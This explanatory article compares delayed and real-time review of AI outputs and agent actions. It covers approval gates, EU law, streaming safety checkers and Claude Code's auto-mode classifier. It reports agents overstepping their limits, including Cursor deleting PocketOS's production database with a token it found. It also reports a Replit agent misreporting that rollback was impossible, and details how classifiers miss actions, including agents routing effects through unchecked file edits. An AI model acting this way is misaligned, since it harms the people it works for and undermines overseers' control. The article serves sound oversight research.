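# Synchronous and asynchronous deployment of AI systems: what delayed review does for safety

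## What synchronous and asynchronous deployment mean

In synchronous deployment, an AI system's output reaches a user or takes effect in the world as soon as the system produces it. In asynchronous deployment, there is a delay during which a person or a program can review the output and stop or change it. A chatbot that answers a customer sitting at the screen is deployed synchronously, while a system that drafts letters overnight for a clerk to read and sign in the morning is deployed asynchronously. The choice affects safety because a reviewer might catch the system's mistakes, and it affects cost because reviewers and waiting customers are both expensive.

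### One refund, handled four ways

Suppose a customer asks an online shop to refund an £80 kettle bought 40 days ago, but the shop only gives refunds for 30 days. The AI model that answers the shop's mail misreads the date, writes a reply granting the refund and orders the payment. What happens next depends on the shop's setup.

| How the shop handles the reply | How long the reply waits | Can a check stop this reply? | What becomes of the mistaken refund |
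|---|---|---|---|
| The reply goes out at once | No time | No | The customer has the promise and the shop pays |
| A second program compares the reply with the order and the refund policy, then releases it | About a second | Yes | The program stops it, if it detects the wrong date |
| The reply waits until an employee approves it | Minutes to a day | Yes | The employee corrects it, if they notice the date |
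| The reply goes out at once and an employee reads it the next day | No time | No | The shop can ask for the money back, or correct the model's instructions for later customers |

How long an output waits is a separate question from whether the review ends before the output takes effect. The one-second check barely delays the reply, yet it can stop this refund. Next-day reading can't, because the reply has already been sent. "Delayed review" can mean that either the output or the reviewer is delayed, and only delaying the output gives anyone a chance to prevent the mistake. Even then, the delay helps only if the output is reviewed in the meantime. If a shop held every reply for an hour while nobody looked, it would have slower service and the same errors.

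### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on AI have long used "in the loop" and "on the loop" for people in very different roles, from workers who label training examples to managers who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace the loop metaphor with a causal test that asks whether there would be an output if the person did nothing.

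Baum and Laux define a person as in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution, a role they call "constitutive". A person is on the loop if the process can produce outputs without them but they can step in to prevent, modify or override one, which Baum and Laux call a "corrective" role. An employee who must approve every refund is in the loop even if they approve each one without reading it, because the definition depends on the person's causal role, not on how well they perform it.

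A supervisor who watches replies go out and lets all of them pass is on the loop. Their watching changes none of those replies, but Baum and Laux still give it some value because the supervisor would have corrected a bad one. If the supervisor steps in and cuts a refund from £80 to £40, they become a necessary cause of that outcome. Live supervision and approval can therefore look identical at the moment of a correction. They differ in the replies nobody corrects, which go out by default under live supervision but each need someone's approval under the other arrangement.

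Baum and Laux then divide work on the loop by its timing.

- **Synchronous:** a person monitors the system in real time and can intervene immediately.
- **Asynchronous:** a person goes through logs or audits at intervals, say daily or weekly. The decisions have already taken effect, so the corrections reach only future behaviour, for example through changed settings or retraining.
- **Anticipatory:** a person sets limits before the system runs, such as a rule that the model may never refund more than £50, and revises them after seeing how they work. Baum and Laux insist on the revising. They class a limit that nobody can revisit as ordinary design.

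They suggest that anticipatory control may still work for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) whose actions are too fast or too numerous for anyone to react to.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of asynchronous oversight in a university course in Germany. Eight tutors oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 statistics students used for their weekly exercises. The tutors read anonymised logs of the conversations, well after the students had read the answers, and gave feedback on the assistant's behaviour in at least five conversations a week. This feedback went into the assistant only once during the study, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before letting it change what students saw. A student who received a bad explanation in week two therefore got no benefit from a tutor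 who spotted it in week three. One of the tutors' main complaints was that they could not see whether their interventions mattered.

Suppose the shop holds the day's refund decisions until six in the evening and releases them after an employee has reviewed them. Baum and Laux call this "synchronous with latency" because the employee can still change each decision before it takes effect, however long the customer waits. This is the least intuitive part of the scheme, since most people would call the arrangement asynchronous when nobody is watching live and the customer waits for hours. The label is awkward, but the reasoning is sound. Correcting today's refund helps in a different way from correcting next month's refunds, and a taxonomy based on delay would group the six o'clock batch with the tutors' logs.

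Baum and Laux discuss batch review as a form of being on the loop, but elsewhere they hold that a mandatory sign-off puts a person in the loop. By that definition, the employee is in the loop if no reply goes out until they have reviewed the whole batch. The employee is on the loop only if the replies go out at six whether or not anyone has reviewed them.

Whether review comes before an action takes effect also depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process and which effect one means. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could object. The same driver is in the loop for lanes and on the loop for routes, and can influence the braking only by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand. Similarly, if the refund email goes out at once but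 the payment takes three days to clear, an employee who reads the exchange the next day can still stop the payment but not the promise.

### Approval gates and veto windows

An approval gate holds an action until a person approves it. A veto window holds an action for a fixed period, after which it goes ahead unless a person has stopped it. Both give a reviewer time to check an action, such as a refund, before it takes effect, and when reviewers aren't busy, a customer could not tell which one was used.

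The scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 puts synchronous and asynchronous deployment at adjacent levels. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts. Baum and Laux object that the scale presents this as another small increase in machine authority, when the person's role has changed in kind. They call the approval requirement a gate, because the process cannot continue without approval, and the veto window a switch, because the process continues unless someone intervenes.

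The practical difference appears when the reviewer is absent. If the employee who handles refunds is ill for a day, replies behind an approval gate pile up and customers grow impatient, but no mistaken refund goes out. With a four-hour veto window, every refund goes out on schedule, including the mistaken ones. A shortage of reviewers therefore causes delay under a gate and unreviewed output under a veto window. Which is worse depends on the case. Delaying a correct refund by a day is a nuisance, but delaying a correct warning about a gas leak could be disastrous. A gate can also fail when a person facing a long backlog clears it by approving everything, a familiar worry with the permission prompts of AI coding agents.

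### Why the words clash, and plainer ones

Outside Baum and Laux's paper, the terms are used inconsistently. In programming, a synchronous call makes the program wait for the answer, so some engineers use "synchronous" for a blocking approval, in which the agent stops until a person responds. But the research team behind AMIE, Google's medical conversation system, uses "asynchronous oversight" to mean that the system holds back its medical advice until a doctor has reviewed it. Both are approval gates, but they get opposite names because the engineers are describing whether the program waits, while the medical team is describing whether the doctor is present during the conversation.

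The term "real-time" can be misleading too. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define real-time oversight as continuous monitoring in which a person can halt, modify or override single outputs before harm occurs. Their example is a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report on a particular patient. The radiologist might do that within a minute or hours later. It counts as real-time because the correction comes before the harm, which is close to Baum and Laux's criterion.

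Using separate terms for when output takes effect and when review happens avoids most of this confusion. A **live channel** delivers the output to the user or lets it take effect as soon as the system produces it, while a **delayed channel** holds the output first to allow time for review. **Prior review** ends before the output takes effect and can stop or change that output. **Later review** happens afterwards and can only repair the damage or change future behaviour. The shop that waits for an employee's approval runs a delayed channel with prior review, and the shop that reads its replies the next day runs a live channel with later review.

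An **automatic check** is a program, often another AI model, that assesses an output without a person. The one-second check on the refund is an example. The channel is still live even though the reply waits for the check, because the customer is still in the conversation and no employee could read anything in one second.

Three more terms describe how well a check works. To illustrate them, suppose the shop's model writes 1,000 replies a day, 20 of them wrong.

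- The **catch rate** is the share of the wrong or harmful outputs that a check or reviewer stops. If the automatic check stops 15 of the 20 wrong replies, its catch rate is 75%.
- A **false alarm** is a harmless output that the check stops or sends to a person. If the check flags 5% of the 980 correct replies, that makes 49 false alarms a day.
- **Escalation** means sending an output from an automatic check to a human reviewer. Here the check escalates 64 replies, the 15 wrong ones and the 49 false alarms.

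Because errors are rare, more than three quarters of those 64 replies are fine, even though the check wrongly flagged only one correct reply in twenty. If the employee recognises 12 of the 15 wrong replies and approves the other three, the two stages together have stopped 12 of 20, a catch rate of 60%, which is lower than that of either stage alone. The catch rate counts only the errors a reviewer stops, so it would be zero for an employee who read everything the next day, even if they identified all 20 errors.

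### What EU law requires of the human

Two provisions of European Union law require human involvement in automated decisions, and they go about it differently.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2016) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the person has expressly consented, the processing is necessary for a contract, or the law authorises it. An organisation that relies on an exception must still protect the person's interests, and one safeguard is a right to obtain human intervention. This intervention normally follows the decision, so it is a form of delayed review.

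When a decision begins is also a legal question. As Baum and Laux note, the EU's Court of Justice held in the *SCHUFA* case that producing a credit score can already be an automated decision, so a person who joins the process after the scoring may be joining after the decision has been made.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, including Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights campaigners, warned that automated decisions could become the default in areas such as employment and credit. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The matter was still open in late October 2026, when White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council had agreed its position and that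 talks could start once the Parliament had settled its own.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates people's credit; ordinary shop refunds are not among them. The wording in force, reproduced on the Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system. The oversight measures depend on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. For most of these systems, the article does not require a waiting time or a sign-off on each decision.

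None of this binds anyone yet. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July, postponed it. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws of Annex I. The legislators gave late technical standards as one reason. According to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it concerned quality management.

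Baum and Laux read Article 22 as requiring someone in the loop and Article 14 as requiring someone capable on the loop, and they argue that the second can protect people better. An employee who must click "approve" on every rejected loan may satisfy the wording of Article 22 without exercising any judgement, while a supervisor with the training, information and authority to stop a bad decision may prevent more harm without intervening in most cases. Their point about rubber-stamping is fair, but the contrast between the articles is not absolute, because Article 14 also requires approval in some cases. Under paragraph 5, when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act permits exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where Union or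 national law treats the double check as disproportionate.

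## Automatic checks that run in real time

An automatic check can screen an answer while the customer waits, or a command just before an AI agent runs it. Holding outputs for hours is worthwhile only if it stops mistakes that these fast checks miss.

### Checking an answer whole or in pieces

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and chat products usually display each token as soon as the model produces it. In the simplest check, the product instead hides the answer until the model has finished. A second model then judges the question and answer together, and the product shows either the answer or a refusal. The user never sees a harmful answer that the check recognises, but every answer takes longer to appear. If the answer is 600 tokens long and the model writes 30 tokens a second, the user waits 20 seconds to see any text, plus the time for the check.

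A developer can remove the wait by displaying text as it arrives and checking it at the end, but the user may have read it by then. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) call the time before the verdict an "exposure window" in *Predict, Don't React*. By default, OpenAI's guardrail software finishes every check before showing anything. Developers can instead send text to the user immediately, which is faster but less safe, according to OpenAI's documentation (*Streaming vs Blocking*).

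As a compromise, the check can judge the unfinished answer every few tokens, and the product cuts the answer off if the check flags it. How much the user has seen by then depends on the buffer, the text that the product holds back until the check has passed it. Without a buffer, a flag at token 320 comes after the user has seen roughly 320 tokens. A 40-token buffer would keep the last 40 hidden, but would add a 1.3-second wait before the first words appear. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode in which Amazon's cloud service scans each chunk of text before releasing it. The standard interval is 50 characters, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), or about nine words.

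Repeated checking can take a lot of compute. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) points out that a check built for whole answers has to reprocess all the text so far each time it runs. If it ran every 32 tokens on a 960-token answer, it would process 14,880 tokens in total.

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard, a family of safety checkers from Alibaba's Qwen Team, avoids this by labelling each new token safe, controversial or unsafe without reprocessing the earlier ones. It flags an answer only after two suspect tokens in a row, which reduces false alarms. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares the streaming and whole-answer versions on English answers using F1, a score out of 100 that combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct. For the largest models, checking unfinished text lowered the score from 83.9 to 81.1.

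The Qwen Team also measured how quickly the streaming version reacts. In about 86% of 813 unsafe answers, it raised its first flag in the sentence that human annotators had marked as the first unsafe one. Answers that included the model's reasoning were harder, and it detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in only about 67% of cases.

Kavumba and colleagues built StreamGuard, a rival to Qwen3Guard that estimates how harmful an unfinished answer is likely to become. For example, an opening that introduces instructions for a weapon contains nothing harmful yet, but most continuations of it will. To train the check, they had four models each write four continuations of every unfinished answer, scored the 16 results for harmfulness and used the average as the target. They compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard on the same 813 unsafe answers, and measured false alarms on harmless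 answers that resemble harmful ones.

| Check (8-billion-parameter models) | Stops by the end of the first unsafe sentence | Stops later | Never stops | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, streaming, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, trained on the worst continuation instead of the average | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |

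These figures can overstate how well the checks protect users, because a stop counts as on time if it comes by the end of the unsafe sentence. Without a buffer, the user may have read most of that sentence already. The unsafe sentence was also the first one in 91% of the answers, so the test provides little evidence about harm that emerges late in a long reply. But the harmless answers were deliberately confusing, so ordinary conversations would probably set off fewer false alarms.

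Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, criticise trained streaming checks for stopping too soon. They had annotators mark the first harmful token in 300 answers and found that Qwen3Guard and another streaming check often stopped well before it, apparently in reaction to keywords. Kavumba and colleagues would count some of those early stops as successes. Stopping early does no harm if the answer does turn harmful, but it can also block harmless answers that begin the same way. The last row of the table shows both effects, with more harmful answers stopped in time but 50% more false alarms. Fang and colleagues' own check, which uses internal signals from an existing whole-answer checker, beats the best trained streaming check by 7.3 points of F1 on average, but the whole lead comes from one of three datasets.

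The check adds very little delay. Kavumba and colleagues measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less than even a small language model needs to write its next token. Rewriting a flagged answer takes longer. The Qwen Team tested a system that used a 40-token buffer and retried, up to five times, whenever the streaming check flagged the text. On a test set made up mostly of harmful requests, the share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 85.7% according to one judging model, and from 64.7% to 95.7% according to another. The average added delay was 70 tokens, or about 2.3 seconds at 30 tokens a second.

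### Which actions auto mode checks

An automatic check can read a whole command before it runs and has any effect, whereas an answer can do harm before it is complete. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, acts through tool calls, which are requests to read a file, run a command or fetch a web page. In manual mode, the developer approves most of these calls. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, does this instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the switch for most subscribers in August, and auto mode has since become the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

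The classifier doesn't examine everything. Anthropic documents a fixed order for handling a tool call:

1. The developer's own rules come first. They can allow an action, forbid it or force a prompt, and a match usually settles the matter without the classifier. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let any program run, such as one that allows every Python command.
2. Read-only actions and edits to files in the working folder go ahead unchecked. The exceptions are edits to certain protected files and the first read outside the folder, which prompts the developer.
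3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and file changes elsewhere on the computer.

A few drastic deletions, such as wiping the home folder, also bypass the classifier, but Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists them among the actions that Claude Code never approves automatically. The exemption for project edits matters more in daily work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* justifies it on the grounds that checking would slow routine coding and that developers can inspect the edits afterwards through version control, so auto mode relies on later review for those edits. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that agents could use such edits to achieve effects that the classifier would have examined if they had come from a shell command.

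### What the classifier sees, and what follows a block

The classifier receives the developer's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's own explanations or the results of its tool calls. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve something. It removes the results because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. Including the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching agents that overstepped. The classifier missed the fewest cases when it didn't receive the developer's messages either, but it then blocked things the developer had plainly asked for.

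The check has two stages. A fast stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the fast one flagged and may let it through. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also let through some dangerous actions, lowering the catch rate from about 93% to 83% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere between 70% and 90%. Anthropic has since described dangerous actions that auto mode stopped inside the company, and an experiment in which it blocked far more than human approvers did.

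Each check calls a model and waits for its reply before the command runs, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says may slightly affect speed and cost.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent a reason, usually just the name of the rule, and the agent looks for another way to do the task. The developer gets a notification and can approve the action for a retry. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for approval. Auto mode resumes once the developer approves the action in that prompt. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

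Some runs have no person available to ask. Anthropic's original design ended such a run when it reached the limit, but under Anthropic's current rules the action stays blocked and the agent keeps working.

The limits of three and 20 catch an agent that the classifier blocks repeatedly. They don't stop a dangerous action that the classifier approves, and an agent that finds an approved route on its third attempt continues without human review.

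### What a fast check lacks

A real-time check runs before the rest of the conversation has happened. Suppose the shop's assistant tells a customer to descale a kettle with vinegar, and the customer's next message mentions that the kettle already has bleach in it. Vinegar and bleach give off chlorine gas, but nothing in the conversation up to that point justified blocking the first answer. StreamGuard's forecasts don't help, because they only extend to the end of the current answer. A reviewer who held that answer for an hour might not have the next message either, but someone reading the full conversation later would. A check can also lack earlier parts of the conversation. Auto mode blocks actions that the developer has ruled out earlier in a session, but Anthropic warns that Claude Code may lose the instruction when it condenses a long conversation.

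Checks on single actions can also miss harm that builds up over many small steps. For example, ten refunds of £40 would each pass a £50 limit. Auto mode partly addresses this by treating a chain of commands as one action. The classifier also reviews everything a helper agent did once the helper finishes a task, but by then the actions have taken effect, so a flag only attaches a warning to the helper's report. Anthropic's catch rate counts actions one at a time, so it leaves out harm that exists only in the total.

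Other failures come from missing facts. The command to delete a computing job looks the same whether the job belongs to the developer or to a colleague, and without tool results the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented. Software can supply some facts quickly. Claude Code now reports to the classifier whether a command would discard unsaved work, and Anthropic has added a check for code about to go to a public repository.

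Giving checkers more facts doesn't solve the problem by itself, however. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 maintenance tasks, many with vague requests such as clearing out old files. The products' checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the permitted targets. Stronger checking models didn't reliably help. One seemed to cut Claude Code's misses from ten in 24 to one, but only because it refused to give verdicts, which Claude Code treats as a block. In a separate comparison of nine models, adding tool results and details such as each target's owner cut false alarms from 25% to 16% but barely changed the miss rate, which went from 58% to 59%.

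This is because 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague doesn't help if nobody has said that colleagues' files are off limits. When Yang and colleagues added a statement of what the agent could touch, the products' miss rates on the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false alarms fell too. With that statement in place, the extra facts cut misses in the nine-model comparison from 9% to 1%. The tasks were ambiguous by design, so the problem may be smaller in everyday work, and the added statements came from the answer key, so statements written in practice may help less. Still, stating the limits in advance, which Baum and Laux would call anticipatory oversight, brought a large improvement without any delay.

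To isolate the effect of authority, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, kept each operation fixed and changed only the evidence about who had permitted it. For example, a refund might be allowed while an employee has delegated authority and forbidden after a manager withdraws it. Qwen3Guard, which looks for harmful content, let through 72 of 80 forbidden requests because their wording was harmless. Two other checkers, which used a written policy and the relevant permissions, classified all 160 test cases correctly, including the 80 permitted requests.

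A fast check can therefore apply clearly recorded permission, but it does worse when it has to infer permission from loose remarks. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as consent to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. If the developer never considered whether the history could be overwritten, no checker can find the answer in the conversation, so the agent has to stop and ask.

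## What a delay gains when an AI agent acts

Stopping an agent so that a person can review its next action takes time, but it may allow the person to prevent irreversible damage.

When a harmful action goes through unchecked, the agent proposes it, it takes effect, and then someone notices the problem, responds, and repairs what they can. With prior review, a person can notice the problem and respond before the action takes effect. A later reviewer has to act quickly to limit damage that may have already begun.

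Agents make it hard for a reviewer to intervene before harm is done. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code wiped a developer's files at that speed. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites an international scientific assessment which found that agents leave people fewer opportunities to intervene when things go wrong.

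### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when some login details didn't match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete data.

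| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April, afternoon | The agent deletes the volume in nine seconds |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive publicly |
| Over the next day | Crane restores a three-month-old backup and helps customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails |
| More than 30 hours after the deletion | Railway still can't say whether it can recover the data |
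| Monday 27 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data |

Railway already had a delay that would probably have prevented most of this. If a customer deleted a volume through the website, Railway kept the data for 48 hours, but the agent sent its request through Railway's programming interface, which deleted volumes immediately. Crane noticed within ten minutes, so a 48-hour window would have left plenty of time to undo the deletion. Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost a volume through the same interface, and a Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the interface, as Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced.

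The recovery was slow partly because nobody could tell Crane what was recoverable. Crane believed the backups had gone with the volume. Railway's Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion had made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. The data came back, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). But recovering the data could not undo the disruption on the Saturday, when drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them.

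There was similar confusion in July 2025, when an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told Lemkin a rollback wouldn't work, but that he recovered the data manually. The Stack (2025) pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. An agent that has just caused damage is evidently unreliable in judging whether the damage is permanent.

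### When prior review pays for itself

A simple expected-loss calculation shows when it is worth holding an action. Let *q* be the chance that the action is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, and *d* the catch rate of the review. Without review, the expected loss per action is *q* × *L*. Review leaves only the harmful actions it misses, so the expected loss falls to *q* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The saving is the difference:

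*q* × *d* × *L*

Prior review is worthwhile if this benefit outweighs the drawbacks of reviewing and waiting, including false alarms.

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful and that a harmful action costs $50,000 on average. Each unreviewed action then has an expected loss of $50. In an experiment by Anthropic, human approvers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. At those rates, human review would save an average of $6.80 per action and auto mode would save $44.50. If a reviewer's time costs $1 a minute and waiting costs nothing, human review breaks even at 6.8 minutes per action.

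A person who reviews only the actions that the automatic check has passed can prevent less loss. The check leaves $5.50 of expected loss, and catching 13.6% of that saves about 75 cents, which pays for 45 seconds of the reviewer's time. The saving is smaller still if the reviewer tends to miss the same actions as the check. Adding a reviewer is worthwhile only if the loss is much larger or the reviewer catches much more than the approvers in the experiment did.

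An engineer at the payroll company Gusto, whom Vorwerck interviewed for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production* (2026), applies roughly this rule informally. The engineer recommends weighing the time saved against what the agent could plausibly get wrong and how catastrophic that would be. The engineer uses auto mode for most work but checks every tool call by hand when the agent is changing production infrastructure. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly similarly argues for letting most steps run within pre-set limits and holding only those where an error would do more harm than the wait. It warns that if every step needs approval, teams quietly bypass the controls to keep things running.

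*q* and *L* are hard to estimate. Even if a company has no record of its agent deleting a database, the chance isn't zero. An average across all actions can also obscure the risky ones, since reading a file and deleting a volume have very different values of *q* × *L*. And under the rule, a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $50,000 is equivalent to a certain loss of $50, but a small company that couldn't survive losing $50,000 should be willing to pay more than $50 to avoid that risk.

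### How much of the loss is still recoverable

Later review can only save what is still recoverable. Let *u*(*t*) be the share of the loss that someone can still recover at time *t* after the action takes effect, after subtracting the cost of the repair. Later review then saves

*q* × *d* × *u*(*t*) × *L*

per action. Here *d* is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer recognises rather than stops. The time *t* includes both noticing the problem and responding to it.

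How fast *u*(*t*) falls depends on the action.

| Action | How recoverability changes over time | What a person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a local file | Stays high if an earlier version exists, but falls as other work builds on the edit | Restore the earlier version |
| Making a bank transfer | High until the payment clears, then drops sharply | Cancel it before it clears; afterwards, ask for the money back |
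| Sending an email | Drops almost to zero once the recipient can read it | Send a correction |
| Leaking a secret | Drops as soon as someone copies or uses it, which the owner may never learn | Replace a leaked password; source code has no equivalent |

Suppose that a transfer takes three days to clear, that the company can recover the whole loss before then and 10% afterwards, and that a later reviewer recognises 60% of harmful transfers. With the same *q* and *L* as before, review on day two saves $30 per transfer and review on day four saves $3. The hurried human approver saves $6.80, which is less than review on day two but more than review on day four. The later reviewer saves more than the approver as long as at least 23% of the loss is still recoverable.

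Few agent actions seem to be irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls made through the company's programming interface. Claude classified 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, as irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. It classified 73% as having a human in the loop in some way. Both figures are rough, because Claude classified each call in isolation and couldn't always distinguish real actions from tests. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where version control makes changes unusually easy to undo, so the irreversible share could rise as agents spread to other work.

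Some companies already treat agents' messages differently from their other actions. A manager at the health technology company Garner Health told Vorwerck about setting auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, lets agents write code overnight but reads their comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Anthropic chose these customers to promote auto mode, but their exceptions are consistent with the table because both customers hold actions that reach other people.

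Inside Anthropic, auto mode has stopped three actions that would have been recoverable to different degrees:

- **A leak.** When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Staff could have taken the report down, but not retrieved any copies that outsiders had made.
- **A mass deletion.** In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, which are small groups of running programs, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Anthropic could presumably have run the jobs again, but would have lost computing time.
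- **Excessive access.** Someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude reached for a role with full administrative control. Withdrawing the role would have fixed this, provided that nobody had misused it first.

In each case Claude then found a safer route or asked the user. These examples don't show how many dangerous actions got through. During a review published in October 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, came to think that Anthropic's internal monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

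### Undo as a substitute for waiting

If *u*(*t*) stays close to 100%, there is little reason to hold an action. Developers can therefore make actions easier to reverse instead of making agents wait. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for this. It argues that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that would carry it out, though checking the process may be better for some work, such as an audit report.

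GoEX is software that runs an agent's actions and tries to keep each one reversible. The method depends on what the agent is changing:

- **Files.** GoEX keeps earlier versions with Git, a standard version-control program.
- **Databases.** GoEX can ask the model for a command that reverses the change, and test that command on a small imitation of the database. Alternatively, it can leave the change provisional until the user accepts it, which gives a firmer guarantee but slows the system down.
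- **Outside services.** GoEX looks for a known reverse action, such as deleting a Slack message that the agent has sent. If it finds none, the model proposes one, and GoEX records whether it worked.

The provisional database change is an approval gate where the user can inspect the result before approving it, rather than having to imagine it from a proposal.

For irreversible actions, GoEX limits what the agent can reach. An assistant might be allowed to read email but not send it. Such a limit would have protected PocketOS without any delay, because a token that could only manage domains couldn't have deleted a volume. Crane complains that every Railway token had full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens restricted to one workspace or project, but admits that the setup process made the broadest kind the easiest to create.

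Patil and colleagues describe a design but don't measure how often its undo works. Two years later, *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that 27 dealt with rollback and that none measured recovery.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, provide some of the missing evidence. Their system saves the agent's working context and its files each time the model makes a decision. If the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier checkpoint, write itself a note about what failed, and resume from there. They tested the system on 82 engineering assignments, each with a hidden list of requirements, and compared it with three alternatives:

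- The agent carries on from wherever it is.
- The agent starts again from the beginning, with notes from earlier attempts.
- The agent carries on, but a second model reviews every action beforehand and rejects the ones it considers unsafe.

AgentRewind completed the most assignments with both models tested, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. When the models simply carried on, GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of assignments and GPT-5.4 mini completed 33.7%. Adding the safety review made GPT-5.4 do markedly worse than simply carrying on, but made little difference to the smaller model.

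This comparison is somewhat unfair to prior review. The test scored completed work, so a reviewer got no credit for stopping an action that would have caused harm elsewhere. The agent also decided for itself when to rewind, so it would not undo a mistake it hadn't noticed. But the result suggests that checking every step can lose more work than going back after an error, at least where going back is possible.

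*DeltaBox* (Dong, 2026) describes a system that saves and restores checkpoints of an agent's files and running programs in milliseconds, where earlier methods took between hundreds of milliseconds and several seconds. It does this by storing only what has changed since the previous checkpoint. Dong built it for training and for searching through possible solutions, but the same speed would make frequent checkpoints practical as a safety measure.

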